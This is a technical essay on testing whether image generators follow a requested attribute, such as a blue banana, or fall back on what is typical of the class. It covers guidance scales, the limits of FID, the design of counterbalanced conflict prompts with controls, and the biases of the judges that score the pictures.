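# Testing whether image generators follow a requested attribute or draw what is typical of the class

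## What a class prior is and how it can pass for control

A conditional generator is a model that produces an output, here a picture, from an input that specifies what the output should be. The input, called the conditioning signal, may be a category label, a number, a sentence or a recording of brain activity. Many requests name a kind of thing (the class) and a property it should have (the attribute), such as a blue banana or a handwritten 4 in green ink.

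Comparing a generator's pictures with the requests is a weak test when nearly all the training pictures of a class share one value of the attribute. A generator that has learned what bananas look like will draw a yellow banana when the request is "a yellow banana", even if the word "yellow" has no effect. In a conflict test, the request specifies a value that the class seldom or never has, so the picture shows whether the generator followed the request or drew what is typical of the class.

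### How a request enters a diffusion model

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the conditioning signal. Training adjusts the network until its squared error, averaged over the training set, is small. To make a new picture, the sampling program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the network's noise estimate, and repeats this for dozens or hundreds of steps. The layout and overall shape form first, and fine detail forms last. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, point out that later steps cannot revise the layout once it is set, even where it conflicts with the prompt.

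A class label is one more input to the network. With text, an encoder first turns the words into lists of numbers, and the network's attention layers then determine how strongly each word affects each region of the picture. Huberman and colleagues mapped these effects and found that in "a howling wolf", the word "howling" affected both the wolf's mouth and a moon that the prompt never mentioned, so a word also brings in things usually associated with it.

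Most diffusion models also have a setting that strengthens the request. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced the label with a blank in a random share of training examples (10%, 20% or 50% in their experiments), so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without a request. At each sampling step they combined the two estimates:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

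Here *z* is the noisy picture, *c* the request, *ε(z,c)* the estimate given the request and *ε(z)* the estimate given the blank. The gap between the two estimates is the change the request makes, and *w* sets how much to exaggerate it, with no exaggeration at *w* = 0. Other papers, such as *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), start from the blank estimate and add *s* times the gap, which is the same rule with *s* = 1 + *w*. Both *w* and *s* are called the guidance scale, so a scale of 1 can mean no exaggeration (*s* = 1) or a doubled gap (*w* = 1).

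Raising the scale makes pictures easier to recognise and less varied, but it cannot create a response to an attribute that doesn't affect the network's estimates. If the estimate for "blue banana" equals the estimate for "banana", the word "blue" has no effect at any value of *w*. The formula then exaggerates whatever distinguishes bananas from pictures in general, including yellow skin.

### Class priors and shortcuts

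A class prior is the frequency of each attribute value within a class. For example, a training set might contain pictures of bananas and blueberries, each correctly labelled with its fruit and colour. If 90% of the banana pictures show yellow bananas and 10% show blue ones, the class prior for bananas is 90% yellow and 10% blue. For blueberries, it might be 90% blue and 10% yellow. In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) write the class prior as *p(a|y)*, the probability of attribute *a* given label *y*, and distinguish the prior in the training data from the one in the generator's output.

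A generator's default can differ a good deal from what is typical in its training data. Nam and colleagues describe BigGAN, an image generator, trained on celebrity photographs with "blond" as a class label. The label produced mostly women, and they observed that generators trained in the ordinary way were significantly more lopsided than their data. Because the label didn't specify sex, it was what is known in conflict tests as a neutral request, one that names the class and leaves the attribute open. Such requests bring out the generator's own default. Counting training pictures would have understated how lopsided that default was.

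Relying on the class prior is an example of what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which every star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is in one of the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but falls to random guessing once the shapes move, because it learned to use location instead of shape. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set can't reveal this, since both rules give the same answer for every picture in it.

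A classifier can take a shortcut by using only part of the picture. A generator has to draw the whole picture, but it can ignore part of the request, and the training objective gives it some room to do so. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, note that standard training minimises error averaged over the pairs of label and attribute in the data. Common pairs dominate that average, and rare pairs tend to come out distorted. Their remedy gives rare pairs more weight, as if label and attribute varied independently. In the fruit example, "banana" alone predicts the right colour for nine banana pictures in ten, so the colour label is needed only for the tenth.

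"A yellow banana" is an aligned request, because it asks for the class's typical value, and "a blue banana" is a conflict request. Blue bananas are a rare pair in this training set. If it had none, they would be an absent pair, and the generator would have to combine a fruit and a colour that never appeared together in training. Having two fruits helps because "blue" is aligned for blueberries and in conflict for bananas. Good blueberries show that the generator can produce blue, but not that the word "blue" in the prompt had any effect.

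Real generators have more trouble with colour when the class has a typical one. In *GenColorBench*, Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested nine text-to-image models on 44,464 colour prompts. Accuracy was higher for clothes, vehicles and furniture, whose colours vary freely, and dropped sharply for animals and for fruit and vegetables. They attribute the drop to colours and objects that occur together in the training data, such as yellow and bananas. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures pool all the requested colours within a category, so they show where control is weak but not what colour the failed bananas were.

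### Why ordinary scores miss it

A class-prior generator always draws the requested fruit but ignores the requested colour and picks a colour from the class prior. Suppose the test requests follow the training frequencies, so that 90% of banana requests are for yellow and 10% are for blue. The generator matches 90% of the yellow requests and 10% of the blue ones, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%. A cruder version that makes every banana yellow scores 90%, since it satisfies every yellow request and fails every blue one. For comparison, the last row of the table adds a generator that responds to the colour request but makes mistakes, getting 85% right whatever the colour.

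| Imaginary generator | Requests at training frequencies | Aligned requests only | Conflict requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the colour from the class prior | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| Always paints the typical colour | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the colour request, with errors | 85% | 85% | 85% |

On the ordinary test, the generator that responds to colour scores lower than one that never does. The problem is worse when the class is more lopsided. If 99% of the class has the typical value, the two generators that don't respond to colour score 98% and 99%. Only the conflict column clearly separates them from the one that does.

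The 10% in that column is pure chance, though it looks like a little control. The figure also depends on how many values the attribute has. If the untypical tenth of the bananas were spread evenly over nine colours, a generator picking from the class prior would produce a requested untypical colour about 1% of the time. A conflict accuracy of 10% would then be well above what the class prior can produce.

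Scores for realism do not help either. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A recognition network called Inception v3 turns each picture into a list of numbers. The evaluator computes the mean and covariance of these lists for a set of real pictures and for a set of generated ones. FID measures the distance between the two summaries, and lower is better. The calculation does not use the requests. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a model that draws a perfect cat for every dog prompt and a perfect dog for every cat prompt. Such a model would have an FID near zero.

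DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, ran a controlled version with 10,000 synthetic pictures of simple shapes. They duplicated the set, treated the copy as a generator's output, and swapped the conditions between pairs of pictures in 30% of the copy, so that a shape might sit several pixels from the position its condition specified. FID stayed constant regardless of the size of the offset. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) reports the same problem with real models, where face generators that ignore the text can still achieve a low FID.

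For 1,000 banana requests at the training frequencies, the generator that picks from the class prior returns about 900 yellow bananas and 100 blue ones. This is the same mixture as in the real pictures, so FID does not penalize it. The generator that makes every banana yellow should do slightly worse on FID because it leaves out the blue ones, but it matches 90% of requests, compared with 82% for the other generator. The two scores rank the generators in opposite orders, and neither shows that the colour request had no effect.

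If the reference set is ordinary photographs, computing FID on conflict requests would penalize a generator for following them. A thousand blue bananas, all exactly as requested, would score badly because they look unlike the reference. Tuning the guidance scale, *w*, on FID can also set it too low. For Ho and Salimans' model of 64-by-64-pixel pictures, FID was best, at 1.55, with *w* at 0.1, and had worsened to 26.22 by *w* = 4, so anyone tuning on FID would choose a scale at which the request has only a weak influence.

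Some distances take the request into account. DeVries and colleagues proposed one that compares pictures and conditions jointly. It rose with the offset when the condition was an outline or a box containing the shape's position, but stayed flat when the condition was only the shape's name. Such a distance can therefore test an attribute only if the condition includes it. Even then, if the test uses training frequencies, the class prior and the request disagree on only one banana request in ten.

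### Three ways of ignoring a request

Conflict tests mainly look for generators following the class prior, which means drawing the right class but replacing the requested attribute with the typical one. A generator asked for a blue banana might draw a yellow one, though it can also fail in other ways. Huberman and colleagues found the same failure with settings and tools. The prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produced a butterfly on a flower, and a woman writing with a dart was drawn holding a pen. In the second case, both "writing" and "dart" influenced the region around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect.

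A generator may also fall back on the value most common over all classes. If its training set is full of brown furniture and brown animals, it might draw the blue banana brown, which is neither the requested colour nor the typical colour of bananas. Real models show signs of this. Butt and colleagues found that all nine models leaned heavily towards black, grey and brown in every category except fruit and vegetables, a pattern similar to that of the colour words in a large collection of training captions. Ordinary tests catch this failure more easily, because a brown banana is also the wrong answer to "a yellow banana". The exception is a class whose typical colour is also the common one overall. If a model draws a brown horse for "a green horse", it may be following either the class or the overall trend.

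The third possibility is that the generator keeps the attribute but loses the class. Asked for a blue banana, it draws blueberries or a blue shape that is not recognisable as a banana. This is also a prior, from colour to fruit. A generator relying on it still passes aligned requests, such as one for a yellow banana, because the association between yellow and bananas is equally reliable in both directions. Classes can also merge. In one trial by Huberman and colleagues, with a badly chosen prompt for the early steps, a request for a howling wolf and a flying bat produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

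Checking only the colour would count the blueberries as a success. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) avoids this for coloured handwritten digits by running one classifier for the digit and another for the colour, and counting an image as correct only if both outputs match the request. Conflict accuracy is likewise the share of images from conflict requests that show the requested class with the requested attribute. It treats all three failures alike, while the reversion rate measures only the first, as the share of these images that show the class's typical value instead of the requested one.

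### Origin in tests of image classifiers

The design comes from research on classifiers, the networks that name what a picture shows. In ordinary photographs an object's shape and surface texture point to the same answer, so high accuracy did not show which one a network was using. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built 1,280 pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, using only source pictures that all four of their main test networks had classified correctly. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard network, 22.1%. Later researchers have disputed what this means. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the texture also covered the background, which gave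 it an unfair advantage. When they suppressed one cue at a time instead, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and only 28% with local shape disrupted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed that the usual score, a ratio, is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) sensibly points out that such pictures measure which cue wins when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The same caution applies to asking a generator for a blue banana, although that test has the advantage of a right answer, which the 2018 study told its human participants did not exist in theirs.

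## Choosing the conflicting requests and their controls

A request for a blue banana creates a conflict only if bananas are nearly always some other colour, either in the training pictures or in what the generator draws when no colour is requested. The tester therefore starts by measuring the class prior, meaning how often each colour appears for that class. The tester then requests colours that go against the prior, and adds control requests to rule out other explanations for a failure.

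### Measuring the prior in training data

If the training data are open, the tester can count how often an attribute occurs in a class. *ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, computes the class prior as the share of an object's annotated instances that have the attribute. It counts an attribute as typical if it is among the object's top three, occurs at least 50 times and covers at least 20% of the instances. That threshold is too low for a conflict test, because if 20% of a class is one colour, 80% is some other colour. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 30 examples and a 55% share. This is still loose, because with only 30 examples, a measured share of 55% is compatible with a true share from about 37% to 73%.

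Counting captions instead of pictures can misidentify what is typical, because people seldom mention what everybody knows. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A tester who trusted such counts would treat green as the banana's typical colour and yellow as the conflicting request.

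Captions can subtly distort a comparison between a generator and its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the share in its training pictures. The generator was on average 12.57 percentage points more lopsided than the training pictures whose captions named the occupation. But captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, against 30% of those showing men, and the prompts had no such words. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that had no gender words and resembled the prompts, the gap shrank to 4.35 points. It was minimal when they used training captions as the prompts. A banana request that mentions no colour is therefore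 best compared with training pictures whose captions mention a banana and no colour. But all banana pictures are relevant to whether blue bananas are rare or absent in the training data, whatever their captions say.

A pair can also be rare simply because one of its words is rare. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed it for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures:

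$$\text{pmi}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The denominator is the rate at which the two words would occur together by chance. Suppose that, in a million captions, 1,000 contain "banana" and 20,000 contain "blue". We would expect 20 captions to contain both words by chance. If only two do, the PMI is log(2/20), or about −2.3, so the pair is rarer than expected from how often each word occurs. If "turquoise" occurs in just 500 captions, the expected number with both "turquoise" and "banana" is only 0.5, so finding none is weak evidence that the pair is unusually rare. PMI also doesn't account for which object the color describes, and a caption with "blue" and "banana" may describe a yellow banana in a blue bowl.

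A low PMI doesn't guarantee that a generator will fail. Qu and Xie used the generator FLUX.1-dev to make pictures for testing CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. FLUX.1-dev drew even the unlikely word pairs realistically, although CLIP recognised objects 14 percentage points less accurately in the least associated pairs than in the most associated ones. Such pairs, for example two objects in one scene, may be easier to draw than an object in an unusual colour.

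### Measuring the default with neutral requests

When the training data are closed, the tester has to judge what is typical from the generator's own pictures. For *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday concepts, without mentioning the attribute of interest. Three prompts used familiar settings and three used odd ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. They generated 100 pictures per prompt and used GPT-4o to answer a question about each picture, such as what shape the cookie was. They counted an answer as a default behaviour if it made up at least 80% of the answers for that concept and attribute. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the combinations of concept and attribute had a default. Including odd settings is a sensible precaution, because a familiar setting such as Christmas may itself be the reason a cookie is tree-shaped.

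Neutral requests are easy to get slightly wrong. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps only the nouns of a prompt, so "A hairy frog is sitting on top of a spotted lizard" becomes "A frog and a lizard". This removes the hair and the spots, but also the sitting, which a tester interested in hair should keep. In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) relaxed "a snowy beach" to "a tropical beach" for a video generator. Because "tropical" is the typical value, this is an aligned request, and the neutral version would be "a beach". Their comparison is still useful because videos from the relaxed prompts closely matched the generator's ordinary output for the rare prompts, as we would expect if the generator were reverting to its default.

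A neutral sample cannot show that a pair is absent from the training data. If 100 neutral requests produce 100 yellow bananas, the generator's true rate of other colours could still be as high as 3%, and even a rate of zero would not mean the training set had no blue bananas. The sample also covers only the attributes the tester thought to ask about. *RAIGen* (2026) instead searches a generator's internal activations for rare attributes without a predefined list.

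### The Does-It and Can-It metrics

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures a generator's defaults and its response to requests on the same scale. Its Does-It metric measures whether a generator varies an attribute that the prompt doesn't specify, and its Can-It metric measures whether the generator produces a value on request. The prompts came from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, with 31 captions for each of 30 object classes. A language model listed 494 plausible attributes, such as "metal" for a table. It also reduced the captions to 930 neutral "coarse" prompts, then inserted one attribute at a time to make 14,641 "dense" prompts.

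A vision-language model then gave each picture *i* a score *s(i,a)* for each attribute *a*, equal to the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the picture showed, for instance, "a metal dining table". Teotia and colleagues left the rest of the prompt out of the question because a living room in the background affected the score. The attribute-concept score for a prompt *p* compares the requested attribute with its rivals:

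$$S(p,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(i,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(|A|-1)}\sum_i \sum_{a' \neq a} s(i,a')$$

Here *n* is the number of pictures and *A* is the set of values for that kind of attribute, such as all the colours. Suppose pictures from a neutral banana prompt average 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue. The score for yellow is 0.9 minus the average of the other two, or 0.75. Green gets −0.30 and blue −0.45. The summary Does-It metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, or 0.5 here. A generator whose pictures averaged the same for every colour would get 1. The summary Can-It metric is the average of *S* for the requested attribute over all the dense prompts.

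| Generator | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which larger generators respond better to requests but vary less without them. Variation without requests does fall with size across all four models, but FLUX.1-dev scores lower on responding to requests than the smaller LDM3.5L. The models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. The effect of the guidance scale is clearer because it was measured within a single model. Raising Flow-Int's scale from 2.0 to 7.5 increased Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315 and reduced Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802. A tester should therefore measure the default at the same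 guidance scale as the conflict requests.

To see where the defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a known set of 12 million captioned pictures and scored the training pictures the same way as the generated ones. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, so neutral requests are a fair stand-in for training counts, though not for every pair. Flying birds were relatively common in the training pictures, but neutral requests seldom produced them, so anyone working from neutral requests alone would have listed "flying bird" as a rare pair.

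Some attributes appeared by default but seldom on request. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings when the prompt did not specify wing position, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. Flow-Int had the same trouble with full refrigerators. The class prior cannot explain these failures, since it favours the requested value. The wording is a more likely cause, and an aligned request, which asks for the typical value, can reveal the problem. If a generator draws a value less often when the prompt requests it than when the prompt leaves it unspecified, its failures on conflict requests with similar wording are weak evidence about the prior.

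Despite its name, Can-It does not test conflicting requests. The language model skipped any attribute that would make a prompt unnatural, so the 14,641 prompts include none like "a blue banana". The formula also suits a conflict test poorly, because it compares the requested attribute with the average of the alternatives. If pictures for "a blue banana" average 0.6 for yellow, 0.4 for blue and 0 for green, yellow and green average 0.3, so blue gets a score of +0.1 even though yellow is higher.

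### Four kinds of pair

Once the tester knows the prior, they need values that oppose it. Ling and colleagues designed a procedure for choosing these values that carries over well to generators. They asked a model for an object's typical value using three differently worded questions, ten times each. If at least 24 of the 30 answers agreed on the expected value, they treated the prior as strong enough to contradict. A language model then proposed six alternatives, and Ling and colleagues dropped any that appeared in more than six of the 30 answers. A further check removed near-synonyms of the typical value, values that occur in natural varieties (such as white for strawberries), and anything an ordinary photograph couldn't show. For a generator, pictures from neutral requests can replace the 30 answers.

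The surviving pairs are not all alike, and a failure means something different for each kind.

Blue bananas may be rare in the training data, leaving the generator only a few examples to learn from. If it draws a yellow one, the prior has probably outweighed the request, provided the generator has learned both the color and the fruit. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "compositional rarity" for combinations that hardly ever occur, although the model may have learned each part well. If the tester asks for an obscure shade on an obscure fruit, the generator may fail because it hasn't learned the shade or the fruit.

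If the training set contains no images of a banana in the requested colour, a generator that draws a yellow one may be defaulting to the typical colour, or it may be unable to combine a colour and a fruit that it can draw separately. Only a search of the whole training set can establish that such images are absent. Testers can't do this for most released generators, so they have to describe the combination as "rare or absent" and leave both explanations open.

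Physically impossible pairs, such as an iron anvil floating on water, are absent from ordinary photographs but may occur in drawings and edited pictures. They often conflict with the usual appearance of other parts of the scene, such as water, reflections and shadows, as well as with what is typical of the class. Any of these conflicts may cause a failure, so it is harder to attribute the failure to what is typical of anvils.

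No picture can satisfy a pair that is contradictory by definition, such as a triangle with four sides. Failing on such a pair is not evidence of whether a generator follows requested attributes, so these pairs do not belong in the conflict score. One or two are still worth including to test the judge, which is wrong whenever it marks one as correct.

The boundaries between these kinds are blurry, and the tester's own opinion is a poor guide to them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, asked 149 people to sort events into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. "Baking a cake inside a freezer" counted as impossible, and "baking a cake inside a sigh" as nonsense. People agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable items and 83% of the nonsense, but on only 63% of the impossible items and 55% of the improbable ones. A second group rated how likely each event was from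 0 to 100. The averages for impossible and nonsensical events were 5.0 and 4.2, too close to tell apart. A tester should therefore ask people to sort the pairs, since ratings of likelihood would not separate the floating anvil from the four-sided triangle.

### Why conflicts must run both ways

If a tester asks only for blue bananas and always gets them, the generator may be following the request, or it may be turning everything blue. Asking for yellow blueberries as well distinguishes these two possibilities. The table adds a less obvious case, a generator that responds to the word "blue" but not to "yellow".

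| Imaginary generator | Yellow banana | Blue banana | Blue blueberry | Yellow blueberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the colour request | right | right | right | right |
| Always paints the typical colour | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Turns everything blue | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Responds to "blue" but not "yellow" | right | right | right | wrong |

The aligned request for a yellow banana is enough to detect the generator that turns everything blue. It doesn't detect the fault in the last row's generator, which gets every banana right because its bananas come out yellow with or without the word "yellow". Only the request for a yellow blueberry shows that the word has no effect.

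In a counterbalanced grid, the tester pairs classes with opposite typical values, so that each requested value matches what is typical of one class and conflicts with what is typical of the other. Every class also gets a neutral request, which provides the chance baseline for the conflict score.

The grid also helps detect partial reliance on the prior. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a linear model estimates two attributes, with a correlation of 0.8, from noisy measurements of both. The best fit for each attribute puts a weight of 0.81 on its own measurement and 0.14 on the other, which helps correct for noise. The model explains 91.9% of the variation in data like its training data and 87.6% when the attributes are uncorrelated. By the same arithmetic, it would explain about 83% if the correlation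 were reversed. A balanced grid corresponds to the uncorrelated case and conflict requests alone to the reversed case, so a generator that relies only slightly on the prior will show it most clearly on the conflict requests.

### Controls for other explanations

A generator that can't draw a blue banana may have trouble drawing anything blue. To check, the tester asks for blue on a class with no typical colour. A data set from Paik and colleagues can help in choosing one. Crowdworkers rated how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, and a clustering program sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical colour, 208 with several and 115, including shirts and cars, that can be almost any colour. These ratings describe people's beliefs, so the tester should still make neutral requests to confirm that the generator's shirts vary in colour. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026),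 in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used a similar control for models that answer questions about pictures. Besides animals with the wrong number of legs, they included abstract pictures for which no answer is typical. A model that fails on the abstract pictures has trouble with counting in general.

The requests for a class should differ only in the attribute, as in "a photo of a yellow banana", "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a blue banana". "A surreal painting of an impossible blue banana" is unsuitable because "surreal" and "impossible" encourage strange colours by themselves. Ling and colleagues banned such words from their captions, along with any mention of the typical value. Conflicting requests to generators should also leave out the typical value, because Teotia and colleagues found that prompts for a bed "without blanket" tended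 to produce blankets. A request for a banana that is "not yellow" would therefore test how the generator handles "not".

Using the same random seed for all three requests removes another source of variation. The seed fixes the noisy picture from which sampling starts, so if the banana changes from yellow to blue between two requests, the tester can attribute the difference to the wording. With different seeds, the same comparison would need many more pictures.

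Testing several degrees of conflict is more informative than testing one. Green bananas are less common than yellow ones but still natural, while blue ones are rare or absent. If accuracy falls steadily as the pair gets rarer, the prior is a plausible cause, but if green fails as badly as blue, something else may be wrong. Rarer colours also tend to look less like the typical one. Ling and colleagues broke ties between candidate values by choosing the one that looked most different from the typical value, and a test built that way cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of visual difference. Where training counts are available, the tester can look for a rare colour close to the typical one and a more common colour further away. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) grades its prompts differently, from factual ones through explicit counterfactuals to ones that leave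 the model to infer the outcome, and a test of attribute control needs the explicit counterfactuals.

### Agreeing on a correct picture

Before generating images, the tester should check whether people agree on what each request means. "A blue banana" could mean blue skin or blue flesh. People can also disagree about an object's typical colour, and *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) notes low agreement for some objects in Paik and colleagues' data.

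The yellow blueberry has a more serious problem, because people recognise blueberries largely by their colour, and a yellow one might look like a small plum or a grape. Photographs of the right answer seldom exist, but the tester can recolour a photograph of a real blueberry and ask people to name the fruit. If they can't, no generator could pass, and the tester has to drop the pair or change the prompt to show more of the plant. Wang and colleagues made their test pictures in a similar way, changing only the property being tested, such as the outline of a stop sign. Two annotators labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the picture was kept only if both chose that answer.

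### A small complete design

The table below lists 20 pairs that follow these rules. The typical values are assumptions until neutral requests confirm them. The last column applies the conflicting value to a class that should have no strongly typical value for that attribute.

| Class | Typical value | Conflicting value | Kind of pair | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | yellow | blue | rare or absent | blue shirt |
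| Blueberry | blue | yellow | rare or absent | yellow shirt |
| Banana | yellow | green | mild, occurs in nature | green shirt |
| Blueberry | blue | green | mild, occurs in nature | green shirt |
| Stop sign | red | green | rare or absent | green car |
| Cucumber | green | red | rare or absent | red car |
| Flamingo | pink | green | rare or absent | green car |
| Broccoli | green | pink | rare or absent | pink car |
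| Tomato | ball-shaped | box-shaped | rare or absent | box-shaped paperweight |
| Brick | box-shaped | ball-shaped | rare or absent | ball-shaped paperweight |
| Snake | scaly | furry | rare or absent | furry monster |
| Rabbit | furry | scaly | rare or absent | scaly monster |
| Ant, from above | six legs | eight legs | rare or absent, nearly contradictory | cake with eight candles |
| Spider, from above | eight legs | six legs | rare or absent, nearly contradictory | cake with six candles |
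| Mouse beside a chair | shorter than the chair | taller than the chair | rare or absent | potted plant taller than the chair |
| Elephant beside a chair | taller than the chair | shorter than the chair | rare or absent | potted plant shorter than the chair |
| Iron anvil in a water tank | on the bottom | floating | physically impossible | toy submarine, floating |
| Beach ball in a water tank | floating | on the bottom | physically impossible | toy submarine, on the bottom |
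| Triangle | three sides | four sides | contradictory | none |
| Square | four sides | three sides | contradictory | none |

The first 18 rows involve 16 classes, since the banana and the blueberry each appear twice. Each class needs one neutral and one aligned request, which makes 32 requests. The 18 conflict requests, the two contradictions and the 16 different controls bring the total to 68. Adding a neutral request for each of the seven control classes makes 75. With the same 30 seeds for every request, the test produces 2,250 pictures.

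Some rows are riskier than others. Some people will say that an ant with eight legs is no longer an ant. The ant is shown from above because a side view could hide legs. A beach ball on the bottom of a tank might be deflated, so the prompt should describe it as full of air. If a pair fails the sorting or recognition check, the tester should also drop its partner to keep the grid balanced.

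## Judging the images and computing the score

The design above produces 2,250 pictures, and a judge must decide which class and attribute value each one shows. The judge can be a person, a measuring rule, a classifier or a vision-language model. Its mistakes affect the score directly, and some judges make most of their mistakes on conflict pictures.

### Four kinds of judge

Human judgments are the standard for checking the other judging methods, because "a blue banana" means whatever people take it to mean. Labelling by hand is slow but often feasible. If three people answer two questions about each of the 2,250 pictures, they give 13,500 answers, which takes about 19 hours of work at five seconds each. People disagree about where blue ends and green begins, so the tester needs several labels per picture and a rule chosen in advance for settling ties.

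A measuring rule is a program that computes the attribute from the pixels, for example by averaging the colour inside the object's outline. It contains no information about bananas, so it can't favour yellow ones. Rules work well for coloured digits or plain shapes on a black background. In a photograph, another program, usually a trained network, has to find the outline first, and it may miss part of an unusually coloured banana. Also, a blue banana under an orange lamp may have few pixels that count as blue.

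A classifier is fast and gives the same answer every time. In *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, Bach, Nguyen and Do (2026) scored a generator of handwritten digits with a classifier trained only on real digits. It correctly identified 99.4% of new real digits. They kept its results separate from those of a classifier built into the model under test, which is sensible because a built-in classifier may share the generator's faults. A separate classifier can still have its own class prior if it was trained on similar images.

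Vision-language models take a picture and a question about it and produce a written answer. The GRADE and DIMCIM tests use them because they need no special training and can handle colour, size and count. Of the available judges, they also have the best-documented tendency to describe what an object usually looks like instead of what the picture shows.

The choice of judge depends mostly on the pictures. A rule is best if the object is easy to isolate and the attribute is easy to measure. If the tester controls the training data, a classifier trained on balanced data is a good choice. For a few thousand pictures of everyday objects, people are the safest option. A vision-language model makes sense when there are too many pictures for people to judge, but only after the tester checks it against human labels.

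### When the judge shares the generator's prior

Suppose a tester trains a colour classifier on the same photographs as the generator, and 99% of the bananas in them are yellow and 1% blue. One generated picture is dim, and its pixels are 20 times as likely to come from a blue banana as from a yellow one. A well-calibrated classifier combines this evidence with the 99-to-1 odds in its training data and gets odds of about 5 to 1 for yellow. Yellow is the best guess for an ordinary photograph, but it is wrong if the generator drew a blue banana as requested. A classifier trained on equal numbers of blue and yellow bananas would have labelled the picture blue. Bright, clear pictures provide much stronger evidence, so this error mainly affects unclear ones.

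Vision-language models can make the same mistake on clear pictures. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an ordinary picture, such as a car with four wheels, and a copy edited to show an unusual count, such as six wheels. An image generator made the pictures, and the researchers checked each pair by hand and regenerated any that failed. The models chose from four counts, which always included the usual one.

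On average, the models were right on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the edited ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures, which accounts for 77% of their errors on those pictures. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have made that share about 33%. The models gave the usual count just as often (39.3%) when they had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, so the list of options was not the cause.

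People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. The comparison with the models somewhat favours people, because each human answer was the majority view of 25 annotators who had passed a trial that included edited pictures, while each model answered once with its reasoning mode off. But turning reasoning on for four of the models raised their accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

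If a perfect generator had drawn all these pictures on request for a conflict test, and the average model from this study had judged them, the generator's measured aligned accuracy would be 91.6%, its conflict accuracy 49.5% and its reversion rate 39.1%. A tester would wrongly conclude that the generator often follows the class prior, because the judge's own reliance on that prior produced the errors.

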